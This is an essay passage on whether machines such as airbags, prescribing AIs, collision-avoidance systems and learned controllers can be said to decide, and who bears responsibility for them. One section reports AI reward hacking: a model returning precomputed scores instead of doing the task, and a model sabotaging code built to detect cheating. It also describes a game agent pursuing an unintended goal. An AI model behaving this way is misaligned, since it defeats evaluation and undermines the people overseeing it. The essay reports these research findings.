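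A bag that fast can kill someone who is too close. NHTSA confirmed the first such death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. The people most at risk were babies in rear-facing seats, short drivers who sat near the wheel, and front passengers, particularly unbelted children, who had slid forward as the car braked before the crash. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths by the start of 2009: 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. It also estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 lives, about 95 for every confirmed death. But more than four-fifths of the people saved were drivers, while almost two-thirds of those killed were children.

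The trigger had no part in this trade-off because it measured the crash, not who was in the seat. People had to change the rules and the hardware instead. In 1997 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* temporarily relaxed the standard so that manufacturers could quickly make airbags less powerful. They did this partly by removing some of the propellant from the inflators, according to a later NHTSA evaluation. Passenger airbags killed 0.234 children per million vehicle-years in 1997 models and 0.065 in 1998 models. Some of the drop probably came from parents putting children in the back, as NHTSA and its partners were urging. The share of parents who reported carrying infants in front fell from 16% in 1996 to 1% in 2000.

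Weaker airbags do not seem to have reduced other people's protection much. SWOV's *estimated risk driver death generally lower when airbags inflate less force* describes a study by the IIHS, which found that people in 1998 and 1999 cars, SUVs and minivans were less likely to die in a serious crash than people in the 1997 versions. Pickup trucks were the exception. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) then required future airbags to pose less risk, particularly to small women and young children.

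Advanced airbags can sense who is in the seat, stay folded if that person is too close, or inflate at different speeds. A system that can do nothing, inflate gently or inflate fully has 1.6 bits of output instead of one, but it still has no discretion if the manufacturer has fixed which sensor readings lead to which output. NHTSA also let manufacturers fit an on-off switch in vehicles without a usable back seat. A parent who turns the airbag off before strapping in a baby has made a decision, even though the switch has only one bit, like the original trigger.

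### Means and goals

Discretion can be about how to reach a goal or about which goal to pursue. A delivery robot that may take any of 1,024 routes to a pharmacy has 10 bits of freedom over means. If a care robot may either fetch one patient's medicine or stay with another who has fallen, it has only one bit of freedom, but that bit determines which patient gets help. The care robot is therefore more relevant to whether machines make moral choices. Psychologists who study how people judge AI have varied the two kinds of freedom separately.

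The line between choosing a method and choosing between people depends on how the specification is written. If the hospital's instruction was "look after the patients", fetching the medicine and staying put are both means to that goal, but the robot still has to favour one patient over the other. A broad goal can therefore make a choice between people look like a choice of method. A narrow goal can have the same effect. An instruction that specifies only the pharmacy leaves open whether the delivery robot speeds past a school, which its author may never have considered. Cost weights like version B's settle some of these choices, because they specify how much one harm counts against another.

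### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows that a controller's authority has little to do with how many options it has. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit but under physician oversight, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI prescribes only topical treatments, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). If it could choose among 15 drugs or refer the patient to a doctor, it would have 16 possible outputs, which is 4 bits, half as many as the fountain valve has.

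Utah already had a prescribing system with a long list of drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that 190 drugs are eligible for a pilot run by the startup Doctronic, and a choice among 190 options comes to 7.6 bits. But the AI handles only refills. Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that it will not issue new prescriptions or change treatment plans. A doctor has already picked each patient's drug, and the AI can at most choose whether to renew it. This system therefore has less discretion than the one for acne, despite its long list.

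Even the refill system worried some doctors. Sunil quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who said the system amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license". A licence gives its holder authority to act, regardless of how many drugs the holder can choose from.

The acne system works from a questionnaire and photographs of the patient's face. It may treat only mild to moderate cases in adults, and severe or complex ones go to a human doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that clinicians take over when a patient isn't improving or needs a non-topical drug. Within those limits the AI is much like Dworkin's first sergeant, since it has to find the right treatment, which is a matter of medical judgement. The company judges the system mainly by its agreement with physicians. Where physicians would disagree about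 which cream to use, more than one answer is acceptable, and the AI has discretion in the strict sense.

*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians check a 10% sample every month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

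The AI could have the same list of drugs in all three stages, and so the same number of bits. The stages differ in whether its output is a suggestion or a prescription. This difference is closer to what Dung calls efficacy, the power to affect the world without human help, than to degrees of freedom. The company is answerable for the results at every stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

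### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

All these counts depend on what a controller can do, but in one sense most controllers can do only one thing. They are deterministic, which means that their internal state and input together fix their output. An airbag trigger that detects a severe enough crash has to fire. It would not have fired in a milder crash, but then its input would have been different.

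Ashby thought that the study of control had to consider everything a machine "might do", provided that "might" had an exact meaning. An engineer can use it to mean the outputs a machine produces across a range of situations. Then the trigger has one bit of variety, because it fires in some crashes and not in others. But the claim that choosing requires alternatives seems to be about alternatives within a single situation. If so, every deterministic controller has zero bits, whether it runs a thermostat or a robotaxi.

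Adding randomness does little to make a controller a decider. Language models commonly pick their words using random numbers, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Such a model has alternatives in the strict sense, but so does the valve that picks one of 32 positions at random.

People may be in the same position. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world a century ago already settled whether a driver would stop at a particular red light. Incompatibilists hold that, in that case, she had no real alternative. Compatibilists reply that a driver who stopped could have driven on in the sense that matters, because her accelerator wasn't jammed and she would have driven on if she had wanted to.

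This reply may imply that everything has alternatives, since the landmine would also have done something different if less weight had been on it. A compatibilist can answer that the landmine has no wants that could have been different. But the reply also implies that a man who is terrified of dogs could stroke one, because he would if he wanted to, even if his fear makes him unable to want to. Many compatibilists have therefore moved from asking what someone would have done to asking what capacities they had, such as the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them.

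List argues instead that whether an agent has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. The driver's exact physical state may allow only one next step, while her beliefs and goals are compatible with both stopping and driving on. Version C might have alternatives in the same way, since saying that it took the pedestrian to be about to cross leaves open how hard the car will brake, even though the network's internal numbers determine this. List can insist on the level that best explains a device's behaviour, so that nobody can create alternatives just by describing the device vaguely. For the fountain valve, that level is the table of positions, which leaves no alternatives open.

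### Frankfurt's cases

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that moral responsibility doesn't require alternatives. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is prepared to make sure he does. In a common version, Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to decide against the action, the device will make him decide in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the device.

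Some critics reply that Jones still had an alternative, if a small one, because he could have begun to lean the other way and set off the device. Defenders of Frankfurt doubt that something so slight could make Jones responsible. Others ask how the device can detect what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees his decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have built more elaborate cases to escape this dilemma but disagree about whether any succeeds.

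Pal's simulated car has a similar structure, because a fixed rule can override the reasoning model and brake hard. Suppose the model has picked hard braking and the car is already carrying it out when the time to collision falls below the rule's limit. From then on the car has only one possible output, because the rule would force it to brake whatever the model picked. If an engineer had removed the rule beforehand, the car would have had several possible outputs, but the model would have produced the braking in the same way. So if the braking was a decision, the process inside the model made it one, and counting the car's outputs would not detect that process.

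## Does it matter whether the behaviour was learned or written by hand?

Nobody decided in advance how hard version C, the trained network, should brake for a particular pedestrian, so one might say that the network decided. The best-known argument about learning machines starts from the same observation, but it is about who is responsible for a machine's behaviour, not whether the machine decides.

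### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued in three steps that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do.

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an event only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
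3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does in that situation.

Matthias thinks the manual for an ordinary machine determines who is responsible for the results, because it describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible unless the candle exploded. But no manual can list the behaviour of a machine that changes its own rules, so responsibility for such a machine can't be divided this way.

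Matthias gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the wait. Matthias concludes that such behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself". This is a weaker claim than saying that the machine decided, since an investigator might also attribute a landslide to the hillside.

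The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says the gap widens as technology becomes more complex and harder for people to control directly, but the argument doesn't depend on complexity. The maker of a learning thermostat, a fairly simple device, can't predict what a particular household will teach it. A network with billions of parameters is far more complex, but if its training has finished, its maker can test the exact policy that customers will use.

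### Earlier choices and known risks

People blame a drunk driver even if he had no control over his car when it left the road, because he had control when he picked up the keys. The lift's manufacturer also made earlier choices, such as how the system would learn, what would count as success and which tests it had to pass before sale. If success meant a low average waiting time, the system could learn to make one person wait a long time to shorten the wait for everyone else. The manufacturer could have added a hand-written rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Unless every lift was out of action, that rule would have got the executive to his meeting, whatever the system had learned.

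Matthias accepts part of this, granting in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The argument is then about the particular half-hour wait, not the sale.

The claim that makers lack foresight is also too broad. Matthias holds that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. A manufacturer that believes this knows before the first sale that some passengers will wait too long, though not which ones. A drug company that knows its pill will cause seizures in one patient in 10,000 can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which patient it would be. Matthias replies that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee about any one lift. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks they took without a guarantee.

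A defender of Matthias can say that nobody is to blame when a reasonable, well-advertised risk goes wrong, but this also happens with machines that don't learn. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician is steering a Mars rover from Earth, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, when the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The rover had learned nothing, and nobody is responsible, so society bears the cost. If learning creates a special problem, it must be that someone *seems* to deserve blame for the lift's behaviour, whereas nobody does for the rover's. Philosophers disagree about how to fill such a responsibility gap, and about whether it exists.

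### Learning that stops and learning that continues

Matthias explains that the lift system learns while in use so that it can adapt to changes in demand. If the 34th floor hosts a week-long conference, for example, idle lifts should wait there until it ends and then go back to waiting elsewhere. Version C, by contrast, finished training before anyone bought the car.

When a policy is frozen in this way, it is much harder to argue that its makers lack control. They can test the exact policy that will run on the road in as many situations as their resources allow. If the policy keeps learning, the version they tested may not be the one that causes the harm, and two units that were identical at the factory can behave differently a month later. Lerch (2023) points out in *All Agents Created Equal?* that the European Commission's 2022 proposal on liability for defective products made the ability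 to continue learning after deployment relevant to whether a product is defective.

The line between the two is not sharp, however. Suppose that a thermostat adjusts its target temperature $T$ each time someone sets the dial to $d$, using the rule

$$T \leftarrow T + 0.1\,(d - T).$$

Suppose a thermostat moves its target slightly each time someone turns the dial, so that if the target is 20°C and someone turns the dial to 22, the new target is 20.2. The rule never changes, so the thermostat has a fixed policy that takes a long history as its input. Its maker could calculate what it will do tonight from a record of every turn of the dial. An airbag's maker doesn't know the inputs in advance either, but the airbag's output depends on a fraction of a second of sensor readings, while the thermostat's depends on months of behaviour by people its maker has never met.

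Language-model agents are hard to classify as either fixed or still learning. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, but an agent that saves notes and rereads them may act differently a week later.

### Collision avoidance, from rules to networks

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for comparing learned and hand-written behaviour, because engineers have built systems for it in several ways. These systems tell the pilot how to avoid another aircraft that comes too close.

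Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II, which US airlines have had to carry on all but their smallest aircraft since the end of 1993. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the main steps:

1. The system extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be.
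2. If both figures are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond.
3. It picks whichever direction gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough.

The full rules are much messier. Version 7 alone made more than 300 separate changes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999). The engineer Michael Castle says only "a small set of people" really understand the logic (quoted in Rosenkrans, *ACAS X*, 2014). *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the logic includes rules "whose justification has been lost", and that an attempt to fix one part had unexpected effects on others.

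In July 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and both crews descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not produce the reversal. Engineers later wrote a change to deal with this situation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes the situation as one of two potential safety problems that version 7.1 was meant to correct.

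This counts against the contrast Matthias draws with conventional programs, whose programmers supposedly control every detail. Someone could in principle trace any TCAS instruction through the rules, but that doesn't mean anyone foresaw it. In the Quoine case, which concerned a deterministic trading program, Singapore's courts looked at what the programmer had known and intended. A court may find little evidence of either for a rule that nobody can now justify.

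ACAS X, the planned successor, replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. Engineers supply a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and a cost for each kind of bad result. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, using

$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[\,c(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,J(s')\Big],$$

where $J(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from situation $s$, $c(a)$ is the cost of giving instruction $a$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that situation $s'$ follows.

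Rosenkrans reports an example in which a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If the chance of a near collision is 60% when the pilot carries on and 10% when the pilot climbs, the expected penalty is 0.6 without an alert and 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 with a "climb" alert, so the system issues the alert. If the chances were 0.5% and zero, the expected penalties would be 0.005 and 0.01, so the system would stay silent. Whoever chose those penalties would have accepted a 1-in-200 chance of a near collision to avoid disturbing a pilot.

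The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe took about ten minutes to compute on a desktop machine and took up about 300 MB. In their tests it cut collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. It also behaved in ways that nobody had written into it. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same height, it may delay its instruction until one of the two ends up higher, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. On approaches to parallel runways it gave 38% more alerts than TCAS, because the engineers had not explicitly included such approaches in their model.

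People wrote the costs for ACAS X and based its model partly on radar data, but a calculation produced the table, with no trial and error. The system is therefore neither hand-coded nor learned in the usual sense.

ACAS Xu is the version for drones, and its tables also cover turns. The turning table contained 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB, too much for the computers certified for use on aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to reproduce it in 2.4 MB. The network's top-ranked instruction differed from the table's in 2.02% of situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters instead of 1.55. The team attributed this to the network's smoother estimates between the table's entries.

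That network was slow, so the team replaced it with 45 small ones, which at first did worse than an updated table. The team traced part of the problem to a penalty that made the table's scores jump abruptly, which is hard for a network to copy. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' outputs. They also changed the training to account for adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight. Near collisions fell from 1.85 per 10,000 encounters to 1.45, just below the table's 1.47. Nobody edited the networks' numbers by hand, but the team clearly had considerable control over what the networks did.

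Small networks trained to imitate the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables may not copy them closely. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five networks from a widely used set. The networks agreed with the tables at least 92% of the time where the tables call for no manoeuvre, but only 57% to 70% of the time where they call for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns, but they used a single large network. Most situations need no turn, so an average over all situations can hide errors in those that do, which matter most.

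Boniol and colleagues then converted the tables into decision diagrams, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation and merge branches that would end in the same answers. The diagrams match the tables in every stored situation. They come to about 1.5 million lines of code, which look like something a programmer might have written by hand.

| Build | Where the behaviour came from | Size | What happens in flight |
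|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Engineers wrote and revised rules | A large body of rules | The software applies the rules |
| ACAS X table | A computer worked it out from a model and costs | About 300 MB | The software compares the stored costs |
| ACAS Xu network | Training on the ACAS Xu table | 2.4 MB | The network estimates scores and the software compares them |
| ACAS Xu diagrams | A program converted the tables | About 12 MB for five, from tables of 944 MB each | The code asks yes-or-no questions |

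The diagrams also allowed a thorough check of the tables. Of ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks, four failed in at least one table. So even the reference behaviour, which involved no neural network, differed from what specialists expected.

### Could only one of them decide?

With one other aircraft nearby, an ACAS Xu table and its diagram give the same instruction in every stored situation. Anyone who says that the table decides and the diagram doesn't must therefore point to an internal difference between them. The obvious one is that the table holds a penalty for each instruction, and the software compares these and picks the instruction with the lowest, whereas the diagram leads straight to one instruction.

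Comparing five stored numbers seems too little to turn a mechanism into a decider. But the numbers matter when there are two other aircraft. Software with the table can look up the costs for each aircraft and combine them, for instance by going with the worse case. The diagram can't do this, because the conversion discarded the costs. The difference in mechanism therefore affects what each could do in other situations, which is a good reason to look inside a controller even if its behaviour so far matches another's.

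Using learning as the criterion gives a different ranking. If only learned behaviour counted as deciding, the network would decide and the table it copies would not, even though the network's makers count every departure from the table as an error. Aviation rules don't make that distinction either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for airliners. After investigating the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac, the US accident investigator NTSB (2026) recommended making ACAS X compulsory on new aircraft and fitting it to existing ones.

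Engineers can also do a controller's calculations before it is put into use. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly works out the best plan for the near future, carries out the first step and plans again. In explicit model predictive control, engineers solve the problem for every possible state in advance and store the answers. Alberto Bemporad, Manfred Morari and colleagues showed in 2002 that, for a broad class of linear systems, the possible states can be divided into a finite number of regions, each with a simple formula for the answer.

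For example, suppose that a car is $x$ metres per second above its set speed, and that the controller can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second in the next second. It chooses the change $u$ that minimises $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, which penalises both the remaining error and harsh corrections. Solving this in advance gives

$$u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x < -2,\\ -x/2 & \text{if } -2 \le x \le 2,\\ -1 & \text{if } x > 2. \end{cases}$$

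A controller that stores these three lines always behaves the same way as one that solves the problem every second. If deciding means weighing options when the situation arises, only the controller that solves the problem on the road could be deciding. But a passenger couldn't tell which one the car had, even if an engineer swapped them overnight.

Learned policies can be converted in a similar way. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method for extracting a decision tree from a trained network. The tree is first trained to copy the network's actions. It then controls the system itself, and is trained further on the actions the network would take in the situations the tree reaches. The training gives extra weight to situations in which a mistake would be serious. One of the resulting trees balances a pole on a moving cart, and the researchers proved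 that this tree was a stable controller.

Trees aren't always a good substitute. When Julian and colleagues fitted trees directly to the collision-avoidance table, trees of up to 100 MB still picked the wrong instruction more than 6% of the time. But a tree extracted from version C could turn out to be version A's single rule, with code identical to what an engineer had typed. If the learned version decides and the typed one doesn't, the only difference between them is how each was produced.

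### Block's lookup machine and the case for history

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. The machine finds one that begins the same way as the conversation so far and produces the next line. Block thought it would pass for an intelligent speaker while having "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. The list would be far too long for anyone to build the machine, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

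If Block is right, a machine can behave like a thinker without thinking, and presumably it can behave like a decider without deciding. His objection is that the machine looks up its replies, which would still be true if trial and error had filled in the same list. His claim about whose intelligence it was would have to change, though, because no programmer would have thought of the replies. Likewise, engineers thought hard about the penalties and probabilities behind the ACAS X table, but nobody thought about its individual entries.

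The view that history itself matters comes from Dretske, who required an agent to have learned its responses. Dynamic programming, the method behind ACAS X, computes the value of each action from a model. Q-learning estimates the same values from experience, and with a limited number of situations and enough practice in each, its estimates converge on the correct ones. If the model is accurate, the two methods can produce identical tables of values. On Dretske's account, only the controller that learned its table acts. Butlin's amended version gives the same result, because the learner came to favour each action for what had followed from it.

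One point in favour of this view is that the two tables need different explanations. One controller climbs because climbing worked for it in the past, and the other because a computer calculated that climbing would work. In later work, Butlin also gives weight to whether a controller can currently search ahead with a model, which neither table enables it to do.

Copying is a problem for Dretske's account. A manufacturer trains one network and installs it in 100,000 cars, none of which has learned anything. If the cars therefore don't act, the account excludes nearly every learned controller in use. If they do count as acting, because training produced their structure, then a decision tree extracted from the network should count too, even if it is only one line of code.

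Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of him, which walks home and greets his friends. Dretske accepted that this creature would have no beliefs, because it has no history. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject Dretske's account. A controller's history seems to matter more for explaining why it behaves as it does, and who shaped it, than for settling whether it is deciding now.

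### Goals that nobody specified

A more practical reason to think that learning matters is that a trained system can end up pursuing something its makers did not intend. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles on the way. In training, running to the end had earned the reward meant for reaching the coin.

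More capable systems can find less obvious routes to a reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a faster program, had instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as sabotaging code meant to detect such cheating. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, which is evidence that developers can control some of this behaviour.

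These results weaken the argument by Formosa and colleagues that programmed objectives count against AI agency. But a controller can follow a score in ways its author didn't intend without any learning. In a simplified version of ACAS X that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, the computed policy gives no alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so a late alert is penalised but can't help. The engineers didn't intend this, and they fixed it by allowing for pilots who respond faster.

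Anyone can read the costs and the model behind ACAS X and work out why it gives no alert. The game-playing agent's reward, by contrast, suggested that it had learned to go to the coin, and the researchers had to move the coin to find out that it hadn't.

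## Is a "decision" only a mechanism we cannot follow?

The researchers who moved the coin couldn't read their own agent's goal from its numbers. Perhaps "it decided" only expresses this kind of ignorance. On this deflationary view, people say a machine decided when they can't trace how it got from input to output, and stop saying so once they can.

In a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, Alan Turing wrote that we have little temptation to see intelligence in a thing if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not. The idea carries over easily to decisions.

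### Kinds of opacity

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three reasons why someone might be unable to trace a mechanism. A firm may keep the workings secret, the observer may lack the training to understand them, or the system may be so large, and its calculations so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access can't follow it. Opening version A's sealed box would end the secrecy, and a mechanic could explain the code to a driver who can't read it, but neither step would make version C much easier to follow.

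Failing to predict something is also different from failing to explain it. Doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve a headache for decades before John Vane explained how it works in 1971. Conversely, an engineer can explain every force on a swinging double pendulum without being able to predict where it will be in a minute.

Neither unpredictability nor the lack of an explanation fits the word "decided" well. A man who orders the same soup every day is still deciding to order it, even though we can predict what he will choose. Aspirin's mechanism was unexplained until 1971, but that did not make its relief of headaches a decision.

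### Two observers, one device

Suppose a car running version C brakes for a pedestrian. An engineer who has studied the network for months can trace how the camera image led to the braking, but a bystander can't.

1. If opacity makes an output a decision, the braking was a decision for the bystander.
2. By the same reasoning, it was not a decision for the engineer.
3. But there was only one braking, and either it was a decision or it wasn't.
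4. So opacity doesn't make an output a decision.

A deflationist can reject step 3. "Decision" might describe a relation between a machine and an onlooker, just as a party can, without contradiction, be a surprise to the guest of honour but not to the hosts.

This is consistent, but it has odd consequences. The car's maker could turn last year's decisions into mere mechanism by publishing an explanation of the network, without changing the car. Likewise, if a neuroscientist could trace what happened in a juror's brain between the evidence and the verdict, the verdict would not count as a decision to the neuroscientist. It seems more natural to say the neuroscientist had found out how the juror decided.

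A more modest deflationist claims only that whether people *say* "it decided" depends on whether they can follow the mechanism. That could be true even if there are objective facts about which machines decide. But it is a psychological claim and needs evidence. In one experiment on a related judgement, explaining a machine's behaviour did not change how much blame people assigned.

### Levels of abstraction

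Some philosophers accept that the answer depends on the observer and build a theory on it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. A wine merchant might consider price and vintage, while a taster considers colour and flavour. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

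- It is interactive, so it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of their examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built around 1960 from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads, with a different colour for each available square. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the matching square. After a win, the operator returns each drawn bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a loss, the operator leaves the drawn beads out. If a box has four red beads and four blue ones, and the machine draws red and wins, the box then holds seven red and four blue, so the chance of playing red next time rises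 from 50% to 64%. After enough games the machine rarely loses.

Someone who sees only the machine's moves, over many games, sees a player that gets better at choosing them, so at that level the machine is adaptable. Someone who also sees the beads and the operator's instructions sees a fixed procedure. The number of beads changes, but the rule for adding and removing them never does, so at this level the machine isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. The same difficulty arose with the learning thermostat. Floridi and Sanders argue that commercial software that learns can likewise be an agent at the level of customers who can't see its code, but not at the level of someone who can.

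This resembles the deflationary view, except that an observer can choose a level of abstraction but not what they are unable to follow. Michie knew about every bead in his machine and could still describe it as a player that was getting better. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends levels as a method for gaining knowledge, which makes them ways of describing a system.

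It still seems wrong that a firm could make its product a moral agent by withholding the code. But Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, so on their account calling the program an agent wouldn't excuse the firm. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to distinguish computers from human moral agents. One difference is that designers can examine a computer's code, while nobody has comparable access to another person.

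But if two people describe the same machine at different levels and only one of them finds an agent, it would help to know whether the agent is really there.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On this test, an intentional description, one that refers to beliefs and aims, can be correct even for someone who knows the mechanism.

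Unpredictability is not enough for a decision. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but the die no more decides than the valve that picks a position at random. Each roll takes about 2.6 bits to record, so 100 rolls take about 258, and there is almost never a much shorter way to describe them. Supposing that the die wants to land on six does not help anyone bet on it, so the die fails the test.

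A deflationist could use the other half of Turing's remark to reply that people see a decision when something appears to have a plan *and* they can't follow its workings. A chess program is a good test of this claim because it clearly appears to have a plan.

Dennett imagines a chess program whose workings are in full view. It runs in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell is either on or off, and a single rule determines its state at the next tick of the clock from how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on, and otherwise it will be off. In principle, one can arrange the cells into a computer that could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10 trillion cells.

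We can predict the program's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. We can also assume that the program is trying to win and look for the best move on the board. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly, but it is far quicker. The program's aim of winning is a real pattern even though every cell is visible.

The deflationist can object that the grid is visible but far too big to follow, so its scale still makes it opaque in Burrell's sense. Dennett answered a similar point in an earlier essay by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order shares and correctly predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. If they don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed something real, even though nothing was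 opaque to them.

A smaller machine is a harder case for Dennett. In 1912 Leonardo Torres Quevedo built one that used a king and rook to checkmate a human player's lone king. It needed only a handful of rules, which a spectator could have followed from a card. Saying "It is trying to trap the king" saves little effort if the rules are almost as short, whether or not the spectator knows them. This may explain why the deflationary view is tempting. The machines we can follow mostly have short mechanisms, and talk of aims does little to simplify an explanation that is already short. The simplicity of a thermostat's mechanism, rather than our knowledge of it, may be why we are reluctant to say that it decides.

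Dennett's account still depends partly on the observer. Two people might attribute different beliefs and desires to someone and predict that person's behaviour equally well overall, while disagreeing about particular cases. Dennett thinks there may then be no fact about which set is the real one. Suppose one analyst treats a robotaxi as protecting pedestrians, another treats it as keeping its passengers comfortable, and both usually predict its behaviour correctly. There might be no answer to which aim explains one gentle stop. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. That should exclude claims that a pebble is playing chess, since the interpreter would have to supply all the moves.

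A real pattern isn't necessarily a decision. The five black bars, for example, are a real pattern but don't decide anything. Dennett's argument shows only that an intentional description can still hold when we fully understand the mechanism.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner had a controller that was simple but opaque to its pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Each push could last about nine seconds, and if the pilots countered it with their trim switches, MCAS could push again five seconds later.

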